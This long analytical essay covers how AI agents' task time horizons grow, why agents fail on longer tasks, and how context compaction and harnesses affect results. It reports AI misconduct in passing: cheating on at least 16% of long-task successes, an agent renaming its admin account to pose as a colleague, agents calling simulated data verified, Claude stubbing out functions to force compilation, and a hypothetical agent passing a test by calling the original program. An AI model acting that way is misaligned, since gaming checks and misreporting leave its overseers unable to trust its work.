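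A noisy estimate for one model affects the doubling time most over short periods. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the central estimates give a doubling time of 104 days. If Opus 4.6's time horizon is instead five hours, the low end of its interval, the doubling time is just over a year. If it is 66 hours, the high end, the doubling time is six weeks. Measured from GPT-4, the same two values give 165 and 104 days. Lee is therefore right that the apparent acceleration around Opus 4.6, which had twice the time horizon of a model only two months older, could be a statistical artifact. The change since mid-2024 is much less doubtful. Time horizons doubled every 137 days even when measured from the top of GPT-4o's interval to the bottom of Opus 4.5's.

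For models up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear growth or hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter. This comparison doesn't settle whether growth has sped up, because the data ended a month after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and include few models from the fast period.

### A possible second speed-up

Growth may have accelerated again in late 2025. In November 2026 METR published a study based on Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on an index of benchmarks Anthropic uses, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks most of the increase comes from AI helping with research. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that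 growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look faster.

The result depends partly on models the public can't use. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks these models rule out a reading that the public models alone could support, in which there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no change in pace before or after it.

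Other companies' models show a much smaller change or none. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says OpenAI measured a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the Epoch index, while Epoch measured 14 points a year since late 2024. In Epoch AI's data on public models, the record score rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If there was a second speed-up by then, it was limited to Anthropic or to unreleased models.

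### Growth rates and levels on other tasks

When METR extended its method to other fields in 2025, it found that time horizons grew exponentially with similar doubling times, but the horizons were very different in length.

If time horizons grow at the same rate in two fields, the field with shorter horizons trails the other by a fixed delay. With a doubling time of four months, a field where horizons are 16 times shorter is four doublings, or 16 months, behind. A field where they are 1,000 times shorter is about ten doublings behind, or about three years and four months. An employer outside software therefore needs to know the current time horizon in their own field as well as the doubling time. Neither can be estimated where every model fails, because a success rate of zero gives no point where the curve crosses 50%. For example, Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of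 the AI-designed evaluations in the November update useful.

Researchers have also estimated time horizons for answers given without any written reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on 37 benchmarks from an earlier study, *Think Fast*, with instructions to answer immediately. *Think Fast* had put GPT-5.5's time horizon at three minutes. The newer paper's best guess for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes, and it mentions a UK AI Security Institute estimate of 30 minutes based only on mathematics. These values are far below a working week, as expected when a model must answer without intermediate steps or tools.

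The estimate for Astra depends heavily on the assumption that it would fail a set of imaginary benchmarks. Astra got at least 98% right on ten of the real benchmarks, so there were too few hard tasks to show where its success rate falls to 50%. A curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks alone gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. With only three imaginary benchmarks, of four, eight and 16 hours, the median estimate was 43 minutes. Leaving out the real benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved gave nine minutes. One reader objected that nothing in the data supports the assumed failures, and the researchers replied that the assumption was plausible but not very principled.

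An increase from three to 19 minutes between April and September 2026 would mean a doubling about every seven weeks. But the interval for GPT-5.5, 50 seconds to 62 minutes, contains the researchers' entire range for Astra, eight minutes to an hour. Astra also had a different prompt, which helped it answer without reasoning. Its improvement is much clearer in the raw scores. It did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its accuracy averaged 19.5 percentage points higher.

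Time horizons also appear to be much shorter on research tasks inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete such tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If each group's tasks are assigned a length in the middle of its range, a logistic curve like METR's through each month's two success rates gives a 50% time horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The time horizon therefore doubled about every five months. This growth is somewhat slower than on METR's tasks, but the gap in time horizons is far larger, since Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours on METR's tasks in February. OpenAI's staff may have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some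 of the growth.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the 80% time horizon from June to October to argue that time horizons on OpenAI's real work have grown far more slowly than METR's trend implies. The same two curves also show slow growth at that success rate, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. Success rates rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, relative to where they started, so the curve became flatter and its 80% point hardly moved. But OpenAI's figures cover tasks of two to eight hours, so 80% time horizons of about a quarter of an hour depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

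## Why do agents fail more often on longer tasks?

The simplest explanation is that a longer task has more steps, and the agent can go wrong at any of them. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake makes the whole task fail, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time.

### How errors accumulate

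| Success per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | less than 0.01% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

The last column is n = ln 0.5 / ln p, the solution to pⁿ = 0.5. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps the agent can manage, so an extra half a percentage point of accuracy helps a strong agent much more than a weak one. Going from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of the manageable task, while going from 90% to 90.5% adds only about 5%. For the time horizon to double every four months, the error rate only has to halve every four months, and the last few halvings would be hard to see on a test of single steps.

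An error counts in this formula only if it ruins the task. The agent in the online shop broke a second test with its first edit, but it noticed and fixed the problem. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its steps but later corrects four out of five of them. Then only 1% of its steps ruin the task, and it has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps, compared with 14 steps if it corrected nothing. Correcting more mistakes can therefore lengthen the tasks an agent can complete as much as making fewer mistakes.

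### A constant hazard rate

Nobody can say exactly how many steps a task has, because a step could be a keystroke or an afternoon's work. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by counting human task time. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task, measured in the minutes a person would need. This chance is the hazard rate. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and an agent's 50% time horizon h then works like a half-life:

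S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success. An agent with an eight-hour time horizon completes a day's work half the time, so it completes two days' work in a row only a quarter of the time.

The proposal makes a prediction that anyone can check. Setting S(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives

t₈₀ = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 × h

Every agent's 80% time horizon should therefore be about a third of its 50% time horizon. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of three equally long stretches of work, its chance of completing all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

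When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with time horizons of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord's curve predicted 19 minutes for the 80% horizon, a difference well within the measurement error. He judged by eye that his curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's logistic curve, although his has one adjustable number instead of two. He presented his curve as a starting assumption and asked for a formal comparison.

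### The gap in newer models

Newer models fit the prediction less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The third column below is 0.322 times the second.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Predicted 80% time horizon | METR's 80% time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes (32–132) |
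| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes (96–402) |

For Opus 4.6, a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% time horizon of almost four hours, but METR's estimate is 70 minutes. The prediction is higher than METR's estimate for all six models. It is well above METR's interval for Opus 4.6, just above it for GPT-5.4, and inside it for the other four. Because all six models attempted the same tasks, a peculiarity of those tasks could push all the results in the same direction.

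### A hazard rate that falls during the task

Ord changed his mind in February 2026 after reading a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026), who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's results. Engineers use this curve to describe how machine parts wear out:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, it is the same as Ord's curve. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so an agent becomes less likely to fail at any given moment as it gets further into the task. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones.

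An agent with a 12-hour time horizon and k = 0.6 has a 14% chance of failing in the first hour of a task. If it reaches the twelfth hour, its chance of failing in that hour is 3.5%. With a constant hazard rate, the chance would be 5.6% in every hour. The falling hazard rate makes short tasks riskier than Ord had assumed and very long ones safer. For this agent, it gives an 80% time horizon of about an hour and 50 minutes, which is within METR's interval for Opus 4.6.

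This explanation is plausible because an agent that misreads its instructions will do so early, and one that has understood the code and has a working plan may have little left to get wrong. In METR's results, people succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would reduce that to 0.4% at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Hamilton's value of k for people is 0.37. He suggests that people recover from mistakes better than agents do, though he warns that the estimates rest on limited data.

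Every model's k was below 1, so Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that hazard rates decline during a task. He was puzzled that Opus 4.5's k was about the same as other models', since an unusually low k would have explained the very large gap between its 50% and 80% time horizons when METR first measured it. Values of k hardly changed as models improved. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout the task, with about the same pattern of decline.

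### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The same results could come from agents whose hazard rate never changes, if some tasks are harder per minute than others. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 1.6 hours, and half are so easy that the half-life is 1,600 hours. The success rates across all tasks would be:

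| Human task time | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 65% | 100% | 82% |
| 4 hours | 18% | 100% | 59% |
| 8 hours | 3% | 100% | 51% |
| 12 hours | 1% | 99% | 50% |

The agent has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes, the same as Opus 4.6. Its success rate falls steeply at first and then levels off, because it fails nearly all the hard tasks once they are a few hours long and the remaining successes are almost all on easy ones. An agent that became more careful as it went along would show the same pattern. Real tasks don't divide so sharply into easy and hard, but GPT-5 solved a third of the tasks of around two hours every time and another third never, which suggests that difficulty does vary a great deal.

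Differences between people could have the same effect on the human results. If METR's contractors varied in ability, the best of them would account for most of the successes on the longest tasks, and the average success rate would fall more slowly than any one person's as tasks got longer.

### How much of the gap comes from the fitted curve

Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons may come from the curve used to estimate them rather than from how agents fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) points out that the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, while real agents occasionally fail them. Even a few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% time horizon and raises the 50% one. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes. The model's 80% time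 horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

Errors in human task times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks are therefore longer or shorter than recorded, so agents fail some supposedly short tasks and complete some supposedly long ones. One method of correcting for this lowers the strongest models' 50% time horizons by about 30% and raises their 80% horizons by about 20%, but METR can't rule out no change or a 60% reduction. For Opus 4.6, the central correction would give a 50% horizon of 8.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 84 minutes. The 80% horizon would still be only a sixth of the 50% horizon, about half the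 fraction that a constant hazard rate predicts.

Cheating probably also widens the gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons. Metavert reports METR's finding that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Counting them as successes inflates the success rate on long tasks, which raises the 50% horizon more than the 80% horizon because the 80% horizon falls at shorter tasks.

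### Running the same task more than once

A success curve can't show whether hazard rates fall during a task or differ between tasks, however many tasks it is based on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this for METR's logistic curve. If the 80% time horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% time horizon, as it is for all six models in the table, the same curve can come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates or from another mixture in which the hazard rate rises during every task. Hamilton's values of k below 1 therefore don't show that an agent's hazard rate falls as it works.

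Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information. Suppose the agent in the example with hard and easy tasks attempts each four-hour task twice. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, the agent is as likely to survive four hours twice as eight hours once, whether the task is hard or easy. It should therefore succeed on both attempts at a four-hour task 51% of the time, the same as its success rate on a single attempt at an eight-hour task.

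If the hazard rate falls during a task, an agent is more likely to complete one eight-hour task than both of two four-hour tasks, because it is less likely to fail in the second half of the long task than in the first. Completing both four-hour tasks is then as likely as completing a single task longer than eight hours. If the hazard rate rises, the equally likely single task is shorter than eight hours. In general, that task is 2^(1/k) times as long as each of the two shorter ones, where k now describes how the hazard rate changes within a task.

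METR has published the results of individual runs, so Zhao could calculate the multiple for each model. For Opus 4.6, it is 1.45, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 1.9. This means the model is about as likely to succeed twice on four-hour tasks as once on tasks of just under six hours, which points to a rising hazard rate. A falling hazard rate would give a multiple above two, but no model's interval is entirely above two, and nine of the ten strongest models in TH1.1 have intervals entirely below it. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the same data, in which the time horizon for four successes out of four was about 2.4 times shorter than for one attempt. A constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter.

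The evidence for a rising hazard rate has several weaknesses. Attempts launched together on the same servers can succeed or fail together for technical reasons, which lowers the multiple. When Zhao used only attempts from separate batches, Opus 4.6's interval widened to 1.2–2.1, and only three of the five models with enough data stayed below two. When he kept only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten models stayed below two. The method also assumes that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones, which can't be confirmed from the data. Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical work and that he checked the proofs. A reader can verify the central argument about two attempts by hand.

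Even a solid result could mean either that the agent becomes more likely to fail as it works or that long tasks are harder from the start, because difficulty grows faster than the time people need. METR's data don't include the same task at different lengths, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test them with an experiment, for example by asking an agent to complete only the first hour of a four-hour task, then the first two hours, and so on, with several attempts at each length.

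### Errors that lead to further errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues ran a controlled experiment for *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2026), using a simple task that required no planning or knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each word a number. In every turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The researchers could make the task as long as they liked without making any single turn harder.

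Most of the models got the first turn right every time, so they clearly knew how to do a single turn, but their accuracy then fell quickly. By the fifteenth turn, Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without written reasoning, had completed fewer than half of its runs without a mistake. If errors were independent, that would correspond to at most 95.5% accuracy per turn, well below its 100% on the first turn, so the models were getting worse at single turns as the run went on.

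To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, some correct and some wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which fits the loss of accuracy with longer inputs. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Models apparently continue the pattern of mistakes in their context. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned before answering mostly avoided it.

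The experiment shows one way a hazard rate can rise during a run, since each small mistake makes a fatal one more likely. How much this affects agents today is uncertain. Nearly all of them now use reasoning, which largely removed the effect in the experiment, and software tasks give an agent test results that can expose a mistake. But an agent that has written a wrong conclusion into its notes may reason correctly from it for hours.

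### Where errors enter a run

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the origin of such mistakes in 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, mostly on research questions and programming. For each run, they recorded the earliest error that led to the failure. Half of these errors occurred within the first 18% of the run, and the failure typically became visible much later. They cite a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents that also found that the first error came early and its symptoms late.

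In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking for Alex, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run's length makes this a failure on a long task, but the agent made the decisive mistakes in only a few steps.

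In 72% of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In most of those runs the agent never mentioned the evidence, and in some it acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief behind the error. Restoring an earlier copy of the agent's state would have been enough to fix the error in only 35 runs, because the fault was usually in the plan or the instructions, which the agent would have followed again.

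Early errors could mean that the hazard rate falls during a task, but they have other possible explanations. If the rate were constant, then on tasks an agent solves half the time, half the fatal errors in failed runs would come in the first 42% of the task. For half to come in the first 18%, the agent would have to solve the tasks less than 3% of the time. But agents often wander for a long time after going wrong, like the one waiting for Alex, and this lengthens the run, so the error comes earlier as a share of it. Long tasks may also be harder from the start because they require a better plan, which would produce early errors too. This explanation would reconcile these runs with Zhao's results, though nobody has tested it directly.

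An AI model, Claude, located the errors, and no human checked how consistently it did so. People had separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and Claude's answer was within one step of theirs in 59% of them. Some failures also had causes other than agent error. In 26 of 58 failed runs from one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the controlling agent, and in 25 of those 26, the scaffold then printed an answer that no agent had given. Such interruptions are probably more likely in longer runs, whatever the model's ability.

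### What high reliability depends on

The choice between these accounts has little effect on the growth of 50% time horizons. METR can estimate the middle of the success curve fairly directly, and if the curve keeps its shape as models improve, every point on it moves at the same rate. In METR's first paper, the 50% time horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% time horizon every 213 days.

The accounts differ widely at 99% success. The table applies each one to an agent with a 12-hour time horizon. The last three rows also match Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes. The last column assumes that the time horizon doubles every four months and the shape of the curve stays the same.

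| Account | 90% time horizon | 99% time horizon | Time until the 99% time horizon is eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate, equal tasks | 1 hour 49 minutes | 10 minutes | 22 months |
| Constant hazard rates, hard and easy tasks | 31 minutes | 3 minutes | 30 months |
| METR's logistic curve | 18 minutes | 19 seconds | 42 months |
| Weibull curve, k = 0.49 | 15 minutes | 7 seconds | 48 months |

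The last three rows agree on the 50% and 80% time horizons, so results at those success rates can't show which row is right. Yet their 99% time horizons differ by a factor of more than 20, and their dates by a year and a half. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. Ord reports that when both curves are fitted to METR's data, their 99% time horizons differ by a factor of 20. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve, which gives the shorter horizon, but considers 99% time horizons deeply uncertain.

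Agents may never reach the highest levels of reliability, even on short tasks. METR tried a curve that assumes a 0.5% chance of failure even on trivial tasks, a rate it based loosely on studies of human error. Under that assumption, a 99.9% time horizon doesn't exist, however long the 50% time horizon becomes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict the agents' reliability. Mahendrakar, in a preprint that Zhao cites, concludes that every forecast of high reliability depends on which account of failure is right. An employer who needs 99% reliability therefore can't use METR's 50% trend to calculate when agents will reach it, and has to test them many times on the work in question.

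## Do agents need longer context windows to finish longer tasks?

The largest context window of any flagship model fell from two million tokens in May 2024 to about one million today. Over nearly the same period, the time horizons METR measured rose from a few minutes for GPT-4o to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Agents therefore did not need a larger advertised window to take on tasks more than 100 times as long. GPT-5 set a time horizon record with less than half the window of GPT-4.1.

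Context may still have mattered in this comparison, because models became much better at using the window they had. Willison relays OpenAI results in which GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on the eight-needle test with inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.4% at one million in June 2025. Usable context and time horizons rose together, but programming skill and much else improved too, so we can't tell from these trends which improvement made the longer tasks possible. Experiments that change an agent's context and keep the model fixed are better evidence.

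### How many tokens a long run uses

Reports of long runs often give very large token counts. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending-machine business. The agent orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and a run lasts up to 2,000 messages. Most runs used around 25 million tokens, 25 times a one-million-token window.

Nearly all of those 25 million tokens were text the model had already read, because every call resent the agent's recent history, limited to only the last 30,000 tokens. If the model wrote half of the 2,000 messages, it made about 1,000 calls of up to 30,000 tokens each, which accounts for the total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs lasted about 124 simulated days, and the history reached 30,000 tokens after 51 days on average. At a steady pace, a whole run would produce only about 73,000 tokens, or 7% of a one-million-token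 window.

Long coding runs produce far more new text. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of several hundred thousand tokens per run on two benchmarks, one on building programs from scratch and one on training small language models. That is too much for a 200,000-token window but would often fit in a window of one million. A year of full-time work would not fit in either, since it would produce about 115 million tokens at the rough rate of 60,000 an hour from the online shop example.

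### How agents continue past the window

The crudest method is to drop the oldest messages when the context is full, as the scaffold in Vending-Bench does. This takes no extra compute, but the original instructions can be among the first messages it drops.

A more selective scaffold clears only old tool output. In the version that Salle and colleagues tested, the scaffold keeps the latest 40,000 tokens of tool output. After each turn, it replaces anything older with a short placeholder if this frees at least 20,000 tokens. The history still shows which files the agent opened, so the agent can reopen them if it needs their contents.

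Compaction goes further. When the context reaches a threshold, usually 90% to 95% of the window, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise its work so far. It then starts a new context containing only the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.

Notes in files aren't lost when the context is compacted, so an agent can keep a list of decisions and unfinished work on disk and read it after each compaction. Some scaffolds also save the complete history to a file and give its location in the summary. These notes help only if the agent reads them. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of every day's business to its scratchpad but never reread any of them.

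When the notes become too long to read in full, the agent needs a way to retrieve the relevant ones. It can search for a word, or the scaffold can turn each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and return the notes closest to the agent's query. Either way, the agent has to suspect that a useful note exists before it will search.

Subagents keep text out of the main context. The main agent gives a subagent a limited job, such as finding where the shop's code computes discounts. The subagent might read 100,000 tokens in its own context and reply with three lines. The main agent receives only the reply, so it may not notice if the subagent misunderstood the job.

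### What two compactions can lose

In one task that Salle and colleagues used, an agent has to rebuild nnn, a file manager written in C. The agent can run nnn and read its documentation, but it can't see the code. Under the rules in its first message, it must not copy nnn into its submission or use the internet, and its program must be original work that doesn't derive from nnn or call it.

Suppose the scaffold compacts the context at 160,000 tokens. By then the agent has read the manual, written eight source files and abandoned one method of drawing the screen because it left stray characters in narrow windows. The agent's summary covers the goal, the purpose of each file, the failing tests and the next step. It includes the rules against copying and internet access but omits the third rule. It also describes how the program now draws the screen, but not why the agent changed the method.

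The agent opens its files again and works until the context is full a second time. It writes the second summary from the first one and the new work, so it cannot restore the missing rule. This time "do not use the internet" becomes "the tests run offline", which is no longer a rule. All the code is still on disk, so the agent can see how far it has got. But no file contains the missing rules or the reason for the redesign. If one test keeps failing, the agent may make it pass by writing a few lines that call the original program. It may also go back to the abandoned way of drawing the screen and get the same stray characters.

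The losses in real runs were similar. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Claude Sonnet 5 did the checking, so these figures depend on its judgement. In records of real users working with coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues also cite an earlier test, mostly of weaker models, in which about 17% of rules such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived.

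An agent won't necessarily break a rule that is no longer in its context, but someone who leaves it alone overnight is relying on those rules. A scaffold can easily preserve the original rules by copying the first message word for word into every new context. It would also have to keep the user's later messages, where many corrections appear.

### Experiments with the model held fixed

Salle and colleagues varied the compaction settings in one scaffold, OpenCode, without changing the models. The compaction threshold ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Their agents had to rebuild programs, train small models, and reproduce the results of research papers (the PaperBench benchmark).

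A longer context made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, both of which have million-token windows. They did as well with contexts smaller than Claude 2.1's window in 2023 as with contexts more than twice that size. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did need more context, scoring 0.38 on PaperBench with a compaction threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 from 260,000 upwards, where it matched the others. Newer models may write better summaries of their work or be better at continuing from them. Developers now train for this. Cursor, for example, includes compaction in the reinforcement learning of its coding model.

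For the GPT models, cutting the compaction threshold from 380,000 to 160,000 tokens raised the number of compactions per run from at most two to between 15 and 28. The lower threshold alone would explain only about a 2.4-fold increase. The agents probably spent much of each new context rereading their own files, so a smaller context can use more tokens overall even when the result is as good.

None of the other methods clearly beat an ordinary summary. Clearing old tool output made little difference. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before the model wrote the summary lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't hurt Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 when its full history was saved to a file, even though this should have helped, if anything. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the experiment used three papers and two runs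 per setting. The models also could never fill more than 38% of a million-token window, so the experiment can't show whether they would do better without compaction.

Tests on shorter coding tasks do compare agents that compact their history with agents that keep all of it. In *AutoCompact* (2026), every run fitted into a 256,000-token window, yet agents that compacted early solved more tasks than the same base model with its full history. The best method raised the pass rate by 9.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. That method included extra training, which may have improved the model in other ways, but a method that only guided the model during the run also beat the full history. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that two open models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, solved as many of these tasks with compaction thresholds of 32,000 and 16,000 tokens as with the full context.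 Its method shortens tool calls and output by fixed rules and doesn't summarise earlier summaries, because each summary of a summary loses more information.

These results fit the finding that accuracy falls as inputs grow. An agent with a shorter context has less irrelevant text to confuse it, and on a short task it has little to remember. Backlund and Petersson similarly found in 2025 that GPT-4o mini ran its business worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 10,000. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) found that compaction brought a gain of 12 percentage points on long repair sessions, but only where the window was small and the agent worked long enough to fill it.

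### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The largest reported effect of context management comes from puzzle games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

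| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses each harness's best score, and those scores come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the difference is 36 points. ARC Prize scores a single run for each setting, so gaps of a point or two aren't meaningful. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

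The adapter changes two things, and ARC Prize did not test them separately. At the "none" setting, Astra presumably had little or no hidden reasoning to keep, yet its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of that gain therefore probably came from compaction or from a fuller record of earlier moves.

OpenAI had made the same two changes for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The official harness had deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It had also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version allowed 175,000 tokens, which the company says is nearly the same amount because most of the text consists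 of grids that take about one token per character. The score therefore rose because the model kept more useful information in a context of nearly the same size. OpenAI ran the test itself and has an interest in the result, though ARC Prize's later figures for Astra are consistent with it.

Other scaffolds have produced larger jumps, but they changed more than memory. Strands Agents, which makes a scaffold, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official harness. Its agent had a command line and could save files, so it could also write programs to help it play. A scaffold can also contain its designer's knowledge of a game. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

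### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. At the 7.5 tokens per line assumed for the shop's code, that is about four million tokens, too many to fit in any current flagship model's context window. The average file, however, has fewer than 3,000 tokens.

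The work took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows. At most four workflows ran at once, each with 16 copies of Claude, so up to 64 copies worked at a time. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the conclusions to a file. A workflow then determined when each piece of data should be removed from memory and saved the results in a second file. All the copies used these two files as shared memory.

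One copy then translated a file, two others looked for mistakes in the translation, and a fourth corrected them. A nearly empty context was an advantage for the reviewers, because they received only the changed code and the translator's reasoning could not influence their review. When the translated parts did not fit together, the compiler produced about 16,000 error messages, and a workflow divided them among the 64 copies. Later the failing tests served as the list of remaining work. Bun's tests make more than a million separate checks, and they worked unchanged on the new version because they are written in TypeScript.

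Some problems could not be split up. Parts of the code depended on each other in circles, and Claude had to plan a new division of the whole project before anyone could fix the errors. The copies also interfered with each other. Minutes after the main translation began, one ran a command that set aside the others' unfinished work. Later, when told to make everything compile, Claude replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner corrected both problems in the workflow's instructions, which every new copy received in full, so no copy had to remember the correction.

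All the tests passed before the merge, and Sumner lists 19 known regressions since then, all fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, and a longer context would hardly have prevented them. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code now runs on the new version of Bun. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an unreleased Claude model.

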